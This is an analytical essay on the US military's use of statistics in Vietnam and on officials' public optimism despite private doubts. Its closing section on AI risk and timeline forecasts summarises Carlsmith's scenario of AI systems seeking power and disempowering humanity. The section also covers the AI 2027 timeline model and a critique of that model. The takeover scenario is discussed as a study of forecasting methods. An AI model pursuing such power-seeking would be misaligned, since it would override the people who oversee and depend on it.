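Nobody could test the nuclear war plan without fighting a nuclear war, but the war in Vietnam produced new data every day. In 1965 the United States sent about 200,000 troops to South Vietnam to defeat the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnamese soldiers. By 1969 it had more than half a million there. According to History News Network, the American command in Saigon could not judge progress by territory captured, as commanders had in the Second World War, so it collected statistics on nearly every part of the war, eventually including peasants' attitudes.

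### Attrition and the crossover point

General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces until 1968, fought a war of attrition. His troops searched for enemy units and tried to destroy them faster than the enemy could replace them. Each month the enemy gained recruits in the South and soldiers from the North, and lost men who died, defected or were captured. The crossover point was when the enemy's losses would exceed its gains and its forces would begin to shrink.

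The crossover point may have been far away, according to estimates in a letter to President Johnson published by the State Department. The command's own intelligence staff expected the enemy to bring in about 7,000 men a month during 1967 and recruit another 7,500, or 174,000 over the year. It expected enemy forces to grow by about 64,000, which implies losses of 110,000. The Americans would have had to inflict nearly 60 per cent more losses to reach the crossover point. The letter described these estimates as too pessimistic. In a forecast printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume IV, Vietnam, 1966*, another official guessed, "though I can't prove it", that enemy losses already exceeded the build-up.

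The enemy's gains in manpower were hard to observe, but American units could count bodies after a fight, so the body count became the main measure of attrition. Officials also used the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each allied death. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, cited a ratio of 4.6 in 1967, up from 3.2 a year earlier, in his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*. But a kill ratio doesn't account for replacements. An enemy that loses 110,000 men and gains 174,000 grows by 64,000, whether the allies lose 20,000 or 40,000.

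Attrition also required the enemy's reinforcements to stay below some limit. In April 1967 Johnson asked Westmoreland whether the enemy couldn't add divisions when the Americans did, and "If so, where does it all end?" According to *Crossover Points*, an account on a veterans' website, Westmoreland replied that he could win with a little over two more divisions, but that it might take three more years or longer. This did not answer the question, because a larger American force would bring the crossover point closer only if North Vietnam did not send more men in response.

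### How reliable were the counts?

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who had been chief of operations analysis at the Saigon command, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Jones (2026) reports that 64 per cent replied. Of these, 61 per cent called body counts "often inflated", and 55 per cent considered the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress. One general, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that many commanders filed false reports to keep their posts.

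The generals gave these opinions after American troops had left, and they could not say how large the exaggeration was. But they were criticising their own units' reports, and Kinnard had promised them anonymity, so they had little reason to invent the problem.

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) notes that body counts mixed civilians with insurgents, who often fought part-time near their own villages. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether pressure for a high count encouraged troops to break the rules meant to protect civilians, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation.

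Even moderate exaggeration of enemy losses could greatly change the crossover calculation. If a quarter of the 110,000 losses expected in 1967 were fictitious or civilian, the real figure would be 82,500, and the Americans would have had to more than double it to reach the crossover point.

### Who started the fights?

Some of the strongest criticism of attrition came from the Pentagon's systems analysts. Enthoven had become assistant secretary of defense for systems analysis in 1965, and in January 1967 his office began a monthly report on the war. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects the report's articles. In one from May 1967, the analysts examined whether attrition was practical. They sorted 56 fights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon, by how the fights began.

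| How the fight began | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 |
| Enemy attacked an American defensive position | 17 |
| Enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving American unit | 13 |
| Americans came upon a dug-in enemy by surprise | 7 |
| Americans attacked a dug-in enemy they knew about | 3 |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 |
| The two sides met by chance | 4 |

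The enemy attacked or ambushed the Americans in 37 of the 56 fights (66 per cent). In another ten, they stood and fought from prepared positions, so the analysts counted 84 per cent of the fights as ones the enemy had chosen. If their losses became too heavy, the enemy could avoid battle, fire mortars from a distance or return to small guerrilla attacks, so the Americans could reach the crossover point only if the enemy kept accepting battle.

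The 56 fights may not be typical, because someone had chosen to describe them in detail, so the analysts also read commanders' reports on 77 operations. Leaving out deaths from causes such as air strikes and mines, they found that 62 per cent of the enemy losses they could classify came from fights the enemy had sought. But the reports described only 38 per cent of all the losses clearly enough to use. Depending on how the rest occurred, the true share could have been from about 22 to 86 per cent. A separate Army study of different battles gave better support, finding that the enemy had started 88 per cent of them.

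In September 1968 the office published a statistical test, covering 30 months, of whether the Americans controlled the pace of the war. If they did, casualties should have risen and fallen with American and allied operations. Instead, changes in the number of enemy attacks accounted for 84 per cent of the month-to-month variation in enemy deaths and 87 per cent in American deaths. The number of large allied operations had almost no relationship to enemy deaths, though the number of days battalions spent on operations accounted for 39 per cent of the variation.

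The Army staff objected that the comparison was unfair because an allied operation counted once, whether it led to one fight or a dozen, while each enemy attack was a fight by definition. They also denied that an enemy who used his freedom mainly to avoid combat held the initiative. The analysts replied that this might be true in a war like Korea, but that in Vietnam the enemy only had to outlast the Americans, and for that he needed to control his losses. They thought he had enough men to continue for at least three more years at the loss rates of early 1968.

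The Army was right about the statistics. If enemy attacks alone explained the deaths, the enemy would have lost about 206 men in each large attack and 30 in each small one. The analysts suggested that in the months when enemy forces attacked most, they were also more willing to stand and fight during allied operations. This is plausible, but a correlation cannot prove it. However, the official records were biased against the analysts' view, because they listed any fight in the area of a large allied operation as one the allies had started. The Army's objections also left the simple counts of who attacked whom largely intact.

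### Did systems analysts lose the war?

A common account blames McNamara's faith in numbers. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, calls him the main force behind the attempt to measure progress in Vietnam. An abstract published by START, a centre for research on terrorism, describes his emphasis on body counts and similar figures as part of an ideology often disconnected from reality.

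McNamara did demand numbers. In February 1966 he and Secretary of State Dean Rusk met Westmoreland in Honolulu. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *1966 Honolulu Conference*, the administration gave the command numerical goals, including bringing 60 per cent of South Vietnam's people under protection by the end of the year. Westmoreland argued that destroying enemy forces had to come first, and McNamara and Rusk agreed. McNamara therefore shares responsibility for the strategy as well as the statistics.

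The case against McNamara's analysts is much weaker. According to a chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, Enthoven was handling changes to the troop deployment plan and the accounting for it in 1966. His office's monthly report began when the war of attrition was already well under way. The report carried a disclaimer on its first page that it did not necessarily reflect the secretary's views, and only about 350 copies were sent out. Dell and Querubin also list ammunition fired and days of large-unit operations among the Army's preferred measures, which reflected its existing belief in firepower. The Marines, under the same secretary of defense, preferred to measure their work in the villages.

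Enthoven's office sometimes made the mistake it criticised in others. In a 1968 article, it used the number of enemy killed as evidence that the South Vietnamese army was improving, and expressed the improvement as an equivalent number of American units. The Army staff pointed out that the article ignored South Vietnamese losses, leadership and missions, and that more enemy dead did not show that the South Vietnamese could take over from American troops.

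### Grading the hamlets

The other main effort was pacification, which meant protecting villages from the Viet Cong and winning them over to the government. American officials created the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to track it. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) treats this system and the estimates of enemy strength as the two measures of the American effort, the first for pacification and the second for attrition.

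The CIA designed the first version of the Hamlet Evaluation System, using a Marine Corps form as its model. American advisers in each district graded every hamlet from A, the most secure, to E. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, and the government hired a consulting firm to make them more objective. From July 1969, the advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and others quarterly. South Vietnamese officials who visited the hamlets helped them answer.

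A computer turned the answers into a grade. It divided most of the questions among 19 topics and started each topic by treating all five grades as equally likely. It then used Bayes's rule to raise the probabilities of the grades that made the answers more likely and lower the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding armed enemy soldiers is 5 per cent in an A hamlet, and 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent in B, C, D and E hamlets. If the only answer is that none were found, the probabilities of A to E become about 31, 30, 23, 13 and 3 per cent. With 5 points for an A and 1 for an E, the average is 3.7, which the computer rounds to 4, a B. It then combined the topics' rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade remained.

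The system's designers asked military officers to estimate the probabilities. The answers varied widely, so the designers discarded the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. The final grade looked objective but depended partly on these averaged guesses.

The advisers also had a conflict of interest, because they graded the districts they were supposed to improve. David Donovan, who watched the process during his tour in Vietnam, later wrote that overworked advisers collected the information hastily or left it to subordinates, and raised their scores over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, because scores tended to fall in the period they studied.

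Officials could add up the people living in hamlets with good grades and announce what share of the population was secure. That share could rise without any village becoming safer. If 600,000 of a province's million people live in secure places and 100,000 others flee from insecure villages to a secure town, the share rises from 60 to 70 per cent.

### How rounding helped to measure the effects of bombing

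The hamlet grades also affected which places the Americans bombed. Planners scheduled over half the air attacks in South Vietnam in advance rather than in response to current intelligence, and they considered a hamlet's grade among other factors.

Dell and Querubin saw that the computer's rounding had created something close to an experiment. In a simplified version with two topics, a hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.5 is rounded to 5 and 5 and gets an A, while one scoring 4.7 and 4.49 is rounded to 5 and 4 and gets a B. Hamlets that were practically identical could therefore get different grades, and those with the lower grade were more likely to be bombed. Nobody in the field could have manipulated such small differences, because the computer never printed the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin recalculated them from old computer tapes and from documents they found at an Army base.

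One study compared about 12,000 hamlets just above and just below the lines between grades. In the following quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a line, against an average of 28 per cent. Over the rest of the American war, the difference was 4.4 points. There was no such difference in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but planners did not receive them.

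Because the hamlets were otherwise similar, Dell and Querubin could attribute later differences between them to the bombing. They divided the difference in each outcome by the difference in bombing, then calculated the effect of going from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points | Average in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | +27 | 38% |
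| Viet Cong political organisation active | +25 | 25% |
| Viet Cong attack on officials, local forces or civilians in a given month | +9 | 16% |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | −25 | 70% |

Bombing therefore seems to have strengthened the Viet Cong and weakened the government. The guerrilla squads were made up of locals, so the first result suggests that more villagers joined the insurgency, not just that fighters moved in from elsewhere. Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely.

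The size of the effect is uncertain. Given the standard error, the guerrilla estimate could be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points, and the calculation extrapolates from a difference of 4.4 points in bombing to one of 26. The estimate also applies only to places that planners bombed because of the grade. They would have bombed an important target anyway if they had good intelligence about it, so the results do not show whether such strikes worked. Most of the outcomes come from the same advisers' questionnaires, but opinion surveys by South Vietnamese interviewers and American records of troop movements show a similar pattern.

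Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between Marine and Army areas. The Marines placed small units in villages and put more effort into development, and hamlets on their side suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks. The two services may have differed in other ways that mattered, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effects of strategy than the rounding is about the effects of bombing.

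### What prisoners told RAND

To learn about the Viet Cong, RAND interviewed roughly 2,400 defectors and prisoners between 1964 and 1968, asking why they had fought and what might make them stop. Leon Gouré, who directed the project for a time, drew early conclusions that encouraged supporters of the bombing. Others at RAND later disputed his conclusions.

Officials could also use the project to argue against the war. In a 1965 memo reproduced by Famous Trials, George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed committing American ground troops and cited the RAND study as showing that the Viet Cong were "deeply committed". Interviews with defectors and prisoners are a poor guide to morale, because the most determined fighters are less likely to give up and captives may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Both problems would make the Viet Cong seem weaker than they were, so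 signs of strong commitment in these interviews deserve more weight than signs of despair.

A later RAND analysis compared men who had volunteered for the Viet Cong with men it had forced to serve. The volunteers were more likely to report economic hardship and grievances against the government, such as the killing of a relative. This fits Dell and Querubin's results but does not isolate the effect of bombing.

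Senior Pentagon officials also used numbers to argue against escalation. In 1967, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, McNamara led an attempt to reduce the bombing of North Vietnam, with quantitative support from John McNaughton, one of his assistant secretaries. Analysts could compare the cost of the raids with the value of what they destroyed, but a poor ratio would show only that bombing was an expensive way to destroy property. The bombing was meant to make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South, and damage estimates could not establish whether it was working.

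### Bad numbers or a bad strategy?

Inflated counts made attrition look more successful than it was, but the strategy would not have worked even if the counts had been accurate. Thayer's colleagues found the strategy's main weakness using the flawed data available at the time. The hamlet data also had some value, since Dell and Querubin could learn from it decades later.

The historian Gregory Daddis, whom Dell and Querubin cite, thinks that the people collecting the data made a serious effort, but that their superiors relied too much on summary statistics and thought too little about what these implied for policy. This explains how a command could collect so much information and still not know whether its strategy was working.

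*Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable 2012), a RAND book about Vietnam and Afghanistan, is more critical of the method itself. It argues that counterinsurgencies are too unpredictable to assess centrally by numbers. The 1968 casualty analysis partly supports this. In II Corps, one of South Vietnam's four military regions, enemy attacks accounted for only 29 per cent of the variation in enemy deaths, and the analysts thought that perhaps neither side held the initiative there. A national total concealed this. But central data can also reveal what local observers miss. An officer watching one village could not know whether bombing or something else had strengthened the guerrillas, but analysts could separate the two by comparing thousands of hamlets. Some officers still saw value in such a system, and an article in Small Wars Journal recommended something similar for Afghanistan.

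Independent counting might have reduced the incentives to exaggerate, but it would not have changed the enemy's ability to avoid battle or given South Vietnam a government that more of its people supported. The most serious fault was therefore in the strategy, and good measurement could at best have exposed it sooner.

By May 1967 the report from Enthoven's office had readers in the State Department, the CIA, the White House and Westmoreland's own command. When the office surveyed its readers in November 1968, 52 of the 55 who replied said the report was useful, but in September the office had still been trying to convince them that a strategy of attrition could not succeed.

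## Why did officials who doubted the Vietnam War defend it in public?

Doubts about the war extended well beyond Enthoven's office. Johnson and McNamara both told colleagues they saw no clear way to win it, sometimes within days of telling the public something more hopeful.

### Johnson's telephone calls

Johnson secretly recorded many of his calls, and the University of Virginia has published transcripts. On the morning of 27 May 1964 he called Richard Russell, an old friend who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. In Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 27 May 1964*, Russell called Vietnam "the damned worst mess I ever saw" and thought it mattered to the United States only psychologically. Johnson feared that China would enter the war if the Americans did, but also that Congress would impeach a president who ran away. Russell didn't think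 Congress would. Half an hour later, in *Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964*, Johnson told his national security adviser that Vietnam was not "worth fighting for", but that he didn't think "we can get out". The Miller Center's *LBJ and Richard Russell on Vietnam (long version)* notes that he didn't express such anxiety in public.

The historian Robert Dallek, interviewed by American RadioWorks, warns against treating these words as a complete account of Johnson's thinking. Johnson sometimes exaggerated his agreement with people like Russell to win their confidence or try out an idea. That explains the call to Bundy less well, because Bundy opposed withdrawal. But Johnson also told Bundy that Senator Mike Mansfield, who wanted to negotiate a way out, had no spine, so he seems to have disliked every option.

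In August 1964 the administration went beyond hiding its doubts. Officials publicly insisted that North Vietnamese attacks on American ships in the Tonkin Gulf were unprovoked, and Congress gave Johnson broad authority to respond. According to Coleman and Selverstone, in *Lyndon B. Johnson and the Vietnam War*, Johnson and McNamara privately conceded to selected people that secret sabotage operations had probably provoked the North Vietnamese. By the time Congress acted, several senior officials, apparently including Johnson, had concluded that the second of the two reported attacks never happened.

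Sustained bombing of North Vietnam began on 2 March 1965. Four days later Johnson told Russell that a man could fight if he saw daylight ahead, but that there was none in Vietnam. *This Day In History* reports that on 31 March he told reporters, "I know of no far-reaching strategy that is being suggested or promulgated." By the next day he had agreed to send two more Marine battalions and to let the Marines do more than guard their base. *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 21 June 1965* records his complaint that he had no military or diplomatic plan for victory and did not believe the enemy would ever quit. In July he approved Westmoreland's request for a force of about 184,000 American and allied troops.

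Another call complicates the impression of a man knowingly sending troops to a lost war. In *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 30 June 1965*, the two men agree that escalating is very risky but that withdrawing would be riskier. An official can expect to fail and still prefer to fight. If he gives the war a 30 per cent chance of success and thinks withdrawal means certain defeat, he will favour continuing whenever he values success at more than about three times the extra losses from fighting on.

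### McNaughton's percentages

McNamara's assistant secretary John McNaughton tried to state what success was worth. His draft plan of 24 March 1965, which Hostos Community College reproduces, divides American aims as follows:

| Aim | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor | 70% |
| Keep South Vietnam and its neighbours out of Chinese hands | 20% |
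| Give the South Vietnamese a better, freer life | 10% |

In public, Johnson stressed his commitment to help the South Vietnamese defend themselves. McNaughton had not calculated the weights he gave to the war's aims, and a simple ranking would have been as informative. The weights were not settled either. According to Time's *Pentagon Papers*, McNamara had that January approved a statement by McNaughton that the real goal was "to contain China".

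If the main aim was to protect American reputation, sending troops would also put more of that reputation at risk. George Ball argued this in 1965, in a passage that Famous Trials reproduces. He wrote that after a large commitment, the United States could not stop short of its full objectives without "national humiliation", and he thought humiliation was more likely than success.

### The SIGMA war games

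The Pentagon had tested escalation in two 1964 war games called SIGMA. According to the Hoover Institution, teams played the decision-makers, without maps or dice. One team represented the United States and South Vietnam, another represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a third, in the first game only, represented China. Senior military, diplomatic and intelligence officials played in the second game that September.

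The games gave little support to the idea that force would make North Vietnam give in. Their director, quoted in War on the Rocks, judged that the North could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment" from South Vietnamese air and commando raids while keeping up its pressure on the South. He was not directly predicting the effect of American bombing, which could do far more damage. The report on the first game also concluded that the policy would need strong backing from Congress and the public.

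The administration began bombing within six months of the second game. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) suggests that American leaders might have avoided tragedy if they had heeded the findings. The leaders had some reason to be sceptical, because the "North Vietnamese" were Americans guessing how Hanoi would behave, and mirror imaging could have misled them in either direction. But even if those guesses were wrong, the game could still show officials that nobody knew what to do if the North endured the bombing and kept fighting. When officials played again in 1966, they were still arguing about how bombing could bring the North to negotiate.

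### What McNamara left out

In the spring of 1965, McNamara held up a captured Chinese machine gun at a televised news conference and boasted that the new American effort was wearing down the Viet Cong (Becker, 2021, *The Secrets and Lies of the Vietnam War*). By the summer, he wrote to Johnson that "the VC are winning now", in a memo published as *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*.

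McNamara's public statements of late 1966 are more interesting because they were mostly true. He returned from Vietnam in October and wrote a secret report, *268. Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. Past Daily records his answer to reporters that month, and the Office of the Historian's *293. Editorial Note* summarises his 5 November news conference at Johnson's ranch.

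| Subject | Secret memo | In public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military position | "somewhat better militarily than I anticipated" | Progress "has exceeded our expectations" |
| Enemy prospects | American forces have thwarted any Viet Cong military victory | A military victory is "beyond their grasp" |
| American troops | Add 70,000 in 1967, then stop at 470,000 | The increase in 1967 will be much smaller than in 1966 |
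| Bombing of the North | Do not increase it, because it has not significantly reduced infiltration | The level of air activity should stabilise |
| Pacification | It has "if anything gone backward" | Military gains allow more emphasis on it |

The public column closely follows the memo's few favourable passages. Elsewhere in the memo, McNamara saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". He estimated that the enemy was losing more than 60,000 dead a year and could more than replace them. He wanted to level off troop numbers and bombing because he thought increasing either would not break an enemy who was waiting for the Americans to tire. But a listener in November could reasonably have taken the levelling-off as a sign that the war was going well. According to Macmillan's *Reading the American Past*, these misgivings stayed in secret documents until the Pentagon Papers appeared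 in 1971.

McNamara was guarded about his doubts even inside the government. *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*, a historian's account of his last years in office, draws on McNaughton's diary. In the spring of 1966, McNamara told McNaughton that he wanted to order the troops out "so bad that I can hardly stand it". At a National Security Council meeting in June, he went along with bombing North Vietnam's oil stores, observing only that no senior military leader recommended anything else. McNaughton thought Johnson had already made up his mind and staged the meeting. Alone with Johnson, McNamara said what they were doing scared him.

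By 1967 McNamara was putting his disagreement in writing. Peter Osnos, an editor of McNamara's memoirs, calls a memo of 19 May his "first written break with the president" in an account of their work together. In it McNamara told Johnson that there appeared to be "no attractive course of action". He sent another memo on 1 November, proposing to halt the bombing of the North and hold American forces at their existing level. Georgetown University's catalogue describes this memo as recommending a major change in policy.

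### How many enemies to count

While McNamara was losing hope, the CIA and the military command were arguing about the size of the enemy force. In 1967 the command put it at just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who had studied captured documents, believed that this figure greatly undercounted the part-time forces, especially the village militia. The CIA wanted to include a realistic figure for the militia in a new National Intelligence Estimate.

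In August, Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, sent a cable arguing that the militia should be left out of the count of enemy forces. He warned that if the total came out at 420,000 to 431,000, reporters would conclude that the enemy had grown by more than 120,000, after the command had spent months describing success. The command's better argument was that the militia included many old people, women and teenagers who rarely left their villages, so adding them to regular soldiers would mislead people about the threat. The CIA's analysts replied that militia members laid mines and booby traps that killed Americans.

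The choice also affected calculations of attrition. The command had expected to inflict 110,000 losses in 1967, which is 37 per cent of a force of 299,000 but only 26 per cent of a force of 425,000. If troops counted dead militia members as enemy losses while the command left living ones out of the total, the enemy would seem to be shrinking faster than it was.

The CIA gave way in September. The November estimate put enemy military strength at 223,000 to 248,000 and discussed the militia without giving a number. Analysts could defend either counting the militia or leaving it out, if they treated earlier years the same way. But Abrams's cable shows that officials were also choosing a definition for its effect on press coverage, and an intelligence estimate could not exceed a figure the command had already made public. Westmoreland always denied deceiving anyone. He sued CBS over a 1982 documentary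 that accused him of deception, and settled in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict.

The estimate came out during a campaign to restore public confidence. On 1 November, the date of McNamara's memo, the Wise Men, a group of senior statesmen, met to advise on the war. In *376. Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Rostow proposed asking them how to "rally and unite our own people" behind the war. On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the end was beginning to come into view. Eight days later McNamara announced that he was leaving. At the end of January 1968 the enemy attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, and many Americans stopped believing the official account.

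### Explaining the public confidence

Officials hid their doubts partly because the policy depended on convincing North Vietnam that the Americans would stay. On the day of the Russell call, Bundy suggested that Johnson could threaten the North without having decided to carry out the threat. He added that officials one level down found it hard to be firm if they did not know what the president had decided. A government cannot easily tell its own public that it is bluffing, which explains some of the secrecy, but the secrecy also kept Congress and voters from judging whether the war was worth fighting.

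It also misled people inside the government. Daniel Ellsberg, who had questioned the nuclear war plan in 1961, worked for McNaughton in 1965 and drafted a speech for McNamara that July. Ellsberg later wrote that he had taken part in a process that "lied both the public and Congress into a war", and that he hadn't known at the time that government experts had predicted catastrophe. He found the predictions when he read the Pentagon Papers, which he later leaked. POV's *In Context* says he had assumed until then that presidents were misled or badly advised. He learned from the papers that some advisers had told every president since Truman that the war was unwinnable.

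In a 1971 essay, Ellsberg argued that presidents had escalated knowingly, despite accurate warnings. Each did what he thought necessary to avoid losing South Vietnam before the next election, and little more, so the result was a stalemate that each passed to his successor. Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon Papers, and Richard Betts agreed in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that leaders had been accurately warned and had usually done the minimum. But they gave more weight to the belief, shared by nearly all those leaders, that the United States had to prevent a communist victory. In their view, the system for informing and advising presidents worked, and the policy failed because nobody in power would give up that aim.

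The decisions of 1965 fit parts of both explanations. Westmoreland had said that the troops he requested would only blunt the current offensive and that winning would take many more, so Johnson approved roughly the number needed to avoid defeat. Yet the *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5* describes a consensus that the United States would neither leave nor "settle for a stalemate". In May 1964, Johnson told Russell that McNamara had hoped they could "get by until November", which supports Ellsberg. But Johnson's largest escalation came eight months after he won the November election, and more than three years before the next one.

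The claim that the system worked overstates how good the information was. In October 1963 the State Department warned that the statistics showed signs of trouble, and Pentagon officials rejected the warning, which turned out to be right. The dispute over enemy strength ended with a number shaped by public relations. Still, bad news did get through. In his memoir *Secrets*, Ellsberg describes presenting a report in April 1966 that even modest pacification goals around Saigon would probably not be met. His audience included a White House official investigating progress for Johnson.

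Loyalty and career concerns may better explain why doubters defended the war in public. After one clash with the war's Senate critics, McNaughton felt guilty about pretending that the answers were simple, and he attributed the pretense to "the pose of a leader". Groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, fits McNamara's silence in the June 1966 meeting but not his memos. Turnover also mattered, because Ball and McGeorge Bundy left in 1966 and the more hopeful Rostow took Bundy's job. Rostow gave Johnson encouraging kill ratios in private, so his optimism was probably sincere. Even McNamara had bursts of enthusiasm, and he once bounced around a room full of maps, promising that for $2 billion he could build a barrier that no infiltrator would get through.

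To tell these explanations apart, historians would need to know what odds each official gave before a decision and whether he changed his position when his incentives changed. Some of McNamara's estimates are on record. In late 1965, he saw about an even chance that the war would be at a stand-off by early 1967 despite reinforcements. Johnson's reasoning is harder to recover from the Pentagon Papers because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Gelb's team worked mainly from files in McNamara's office and interviewed nobody.

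On 31 March 1968 Johnson announced that he would not run again, so he no longer had an election of his own to lose. He limited the bombing and opened talks, but did not give up South Vietnam. This fits Gelb and Betts's explanation better than a purely electoral one, although he still had his party's candidate and his own reputation to consider. He had told Senator Eugene McCarthy in 1966 that he could not be "the architect of surrender".

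## Do numerical estimates of AI risk and timelines repeat these faults?

McNaughton chose his figures of 70, 20 and 10 per cent to express a judgement, though they looked like measurements. People who estimate the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI often choose their figures in the same way, and those figures have several of the weaknesses of the nuclear calculations. Forecasts of how fast AI will improve are easier to correct, because forecasters can find out within a year or two if they were badly wrong.

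### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on such risks. He broke the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
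| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

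The product is about 5 per cent.

Small changes to the probabilities of the premises have a large effect on the overall estimate. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points gives just under 2 per cent. Someone who thinks a premise is 40 per cent likely would find it hard to say why it is not 50. Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise and got results from about 1 to 40 per cent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

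The formula for the probability of destroying a missile silo was also sensitive to its inputs, but engineers could measure some of them in test flights, and nobody can run trials of Carlsmith's fifth premise. Carlsmith was still more careful than Kahn or the Pentagon officials who forecast deaths to the nearest million. He explained each figure, called the overall estimate unstable and invited readers to substitute their own numbers.

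Carlsmith also discussed the main objections to multiplying probabilities in this way. People may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that AI is hard to control, and that two steps are each 85 per cent likely if it is hard and 10 per cent likely if it is easy. Each step then has a 40 per cent chance overall. Multiplying these chances gives 16 per cent, but the chance that both steps happen is about 30 per cent. To get this right, the forecaster has to give the second step a 74 per cent chance once the first has happened, which may feel much too high.

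Splitting an argument into many premises can also make the final probability too low. A forecaster who never gives a premise more than 90 per cent will get at most about 35 per cent from ten nearly certain premises (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Carlsmith checked for this bias by rewriting his argument with three premises, and again got about 5 per cent. But he admitted that the check did little to remove the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

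Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one scenario also leaves out disasters that could happen in other ways. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a less sophisticated system might seek power. Carlsmith therefore treated the result of his multiplication as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. He deliberately excluded dangers that do not involve AI seeking power, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

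These objections suggest that 5 per cent was too low. Carlsmith also had doubts that suggested it was too high. His scenario was a very specific vision of the future, and such visions are usually wrong. He had also discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues, who were much more worried about AI than most people.

A combined estimate also depends on the type of average used. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argued that averages mislead when the probabilities in a chain could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and calculated a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Online commenters on it disagreed about which average to use. If one forecaster says 1 per cent and another says 25 per cent, the ordinary average is 13 per cent, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 5 per cent. Switching from the first to the second more than halves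 the combined estimate without any new evidence.

### From biological anchors to AI 2027

Carlsmith's first premise is a forecast of when AI will reach a certain level, and he based his 65 per cent partly on other research at Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra had written a draft report there in 2020 that became known as "biological anchors". She used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then projected when developers could afford it. Nobody knew whether AI would need as much computation as a brain, or how much a brain performs. If the amount of computation developers can afford doubles every year, overestimating the requirement a thousandfold makes the forecast date about ten years too late.

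By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from the performance of AI systems themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that time horizons were growing exponentially.

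The AI Futures Project used this trend in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of the project's forecasters had 2027 as their median estimate, but they considered it plausible and published a model to support it. The model estimated when AI could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. It started with an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to the doubling time staying the same, and about 40 per cent to each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before.

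The most detailed criticism came from titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). Writing under a pseudonym, titotal is a computational physicist who worked through the code and wrote out the equation for the accelerating version. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. When a Reddit user changed the starting value to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026, with a median of 2035.

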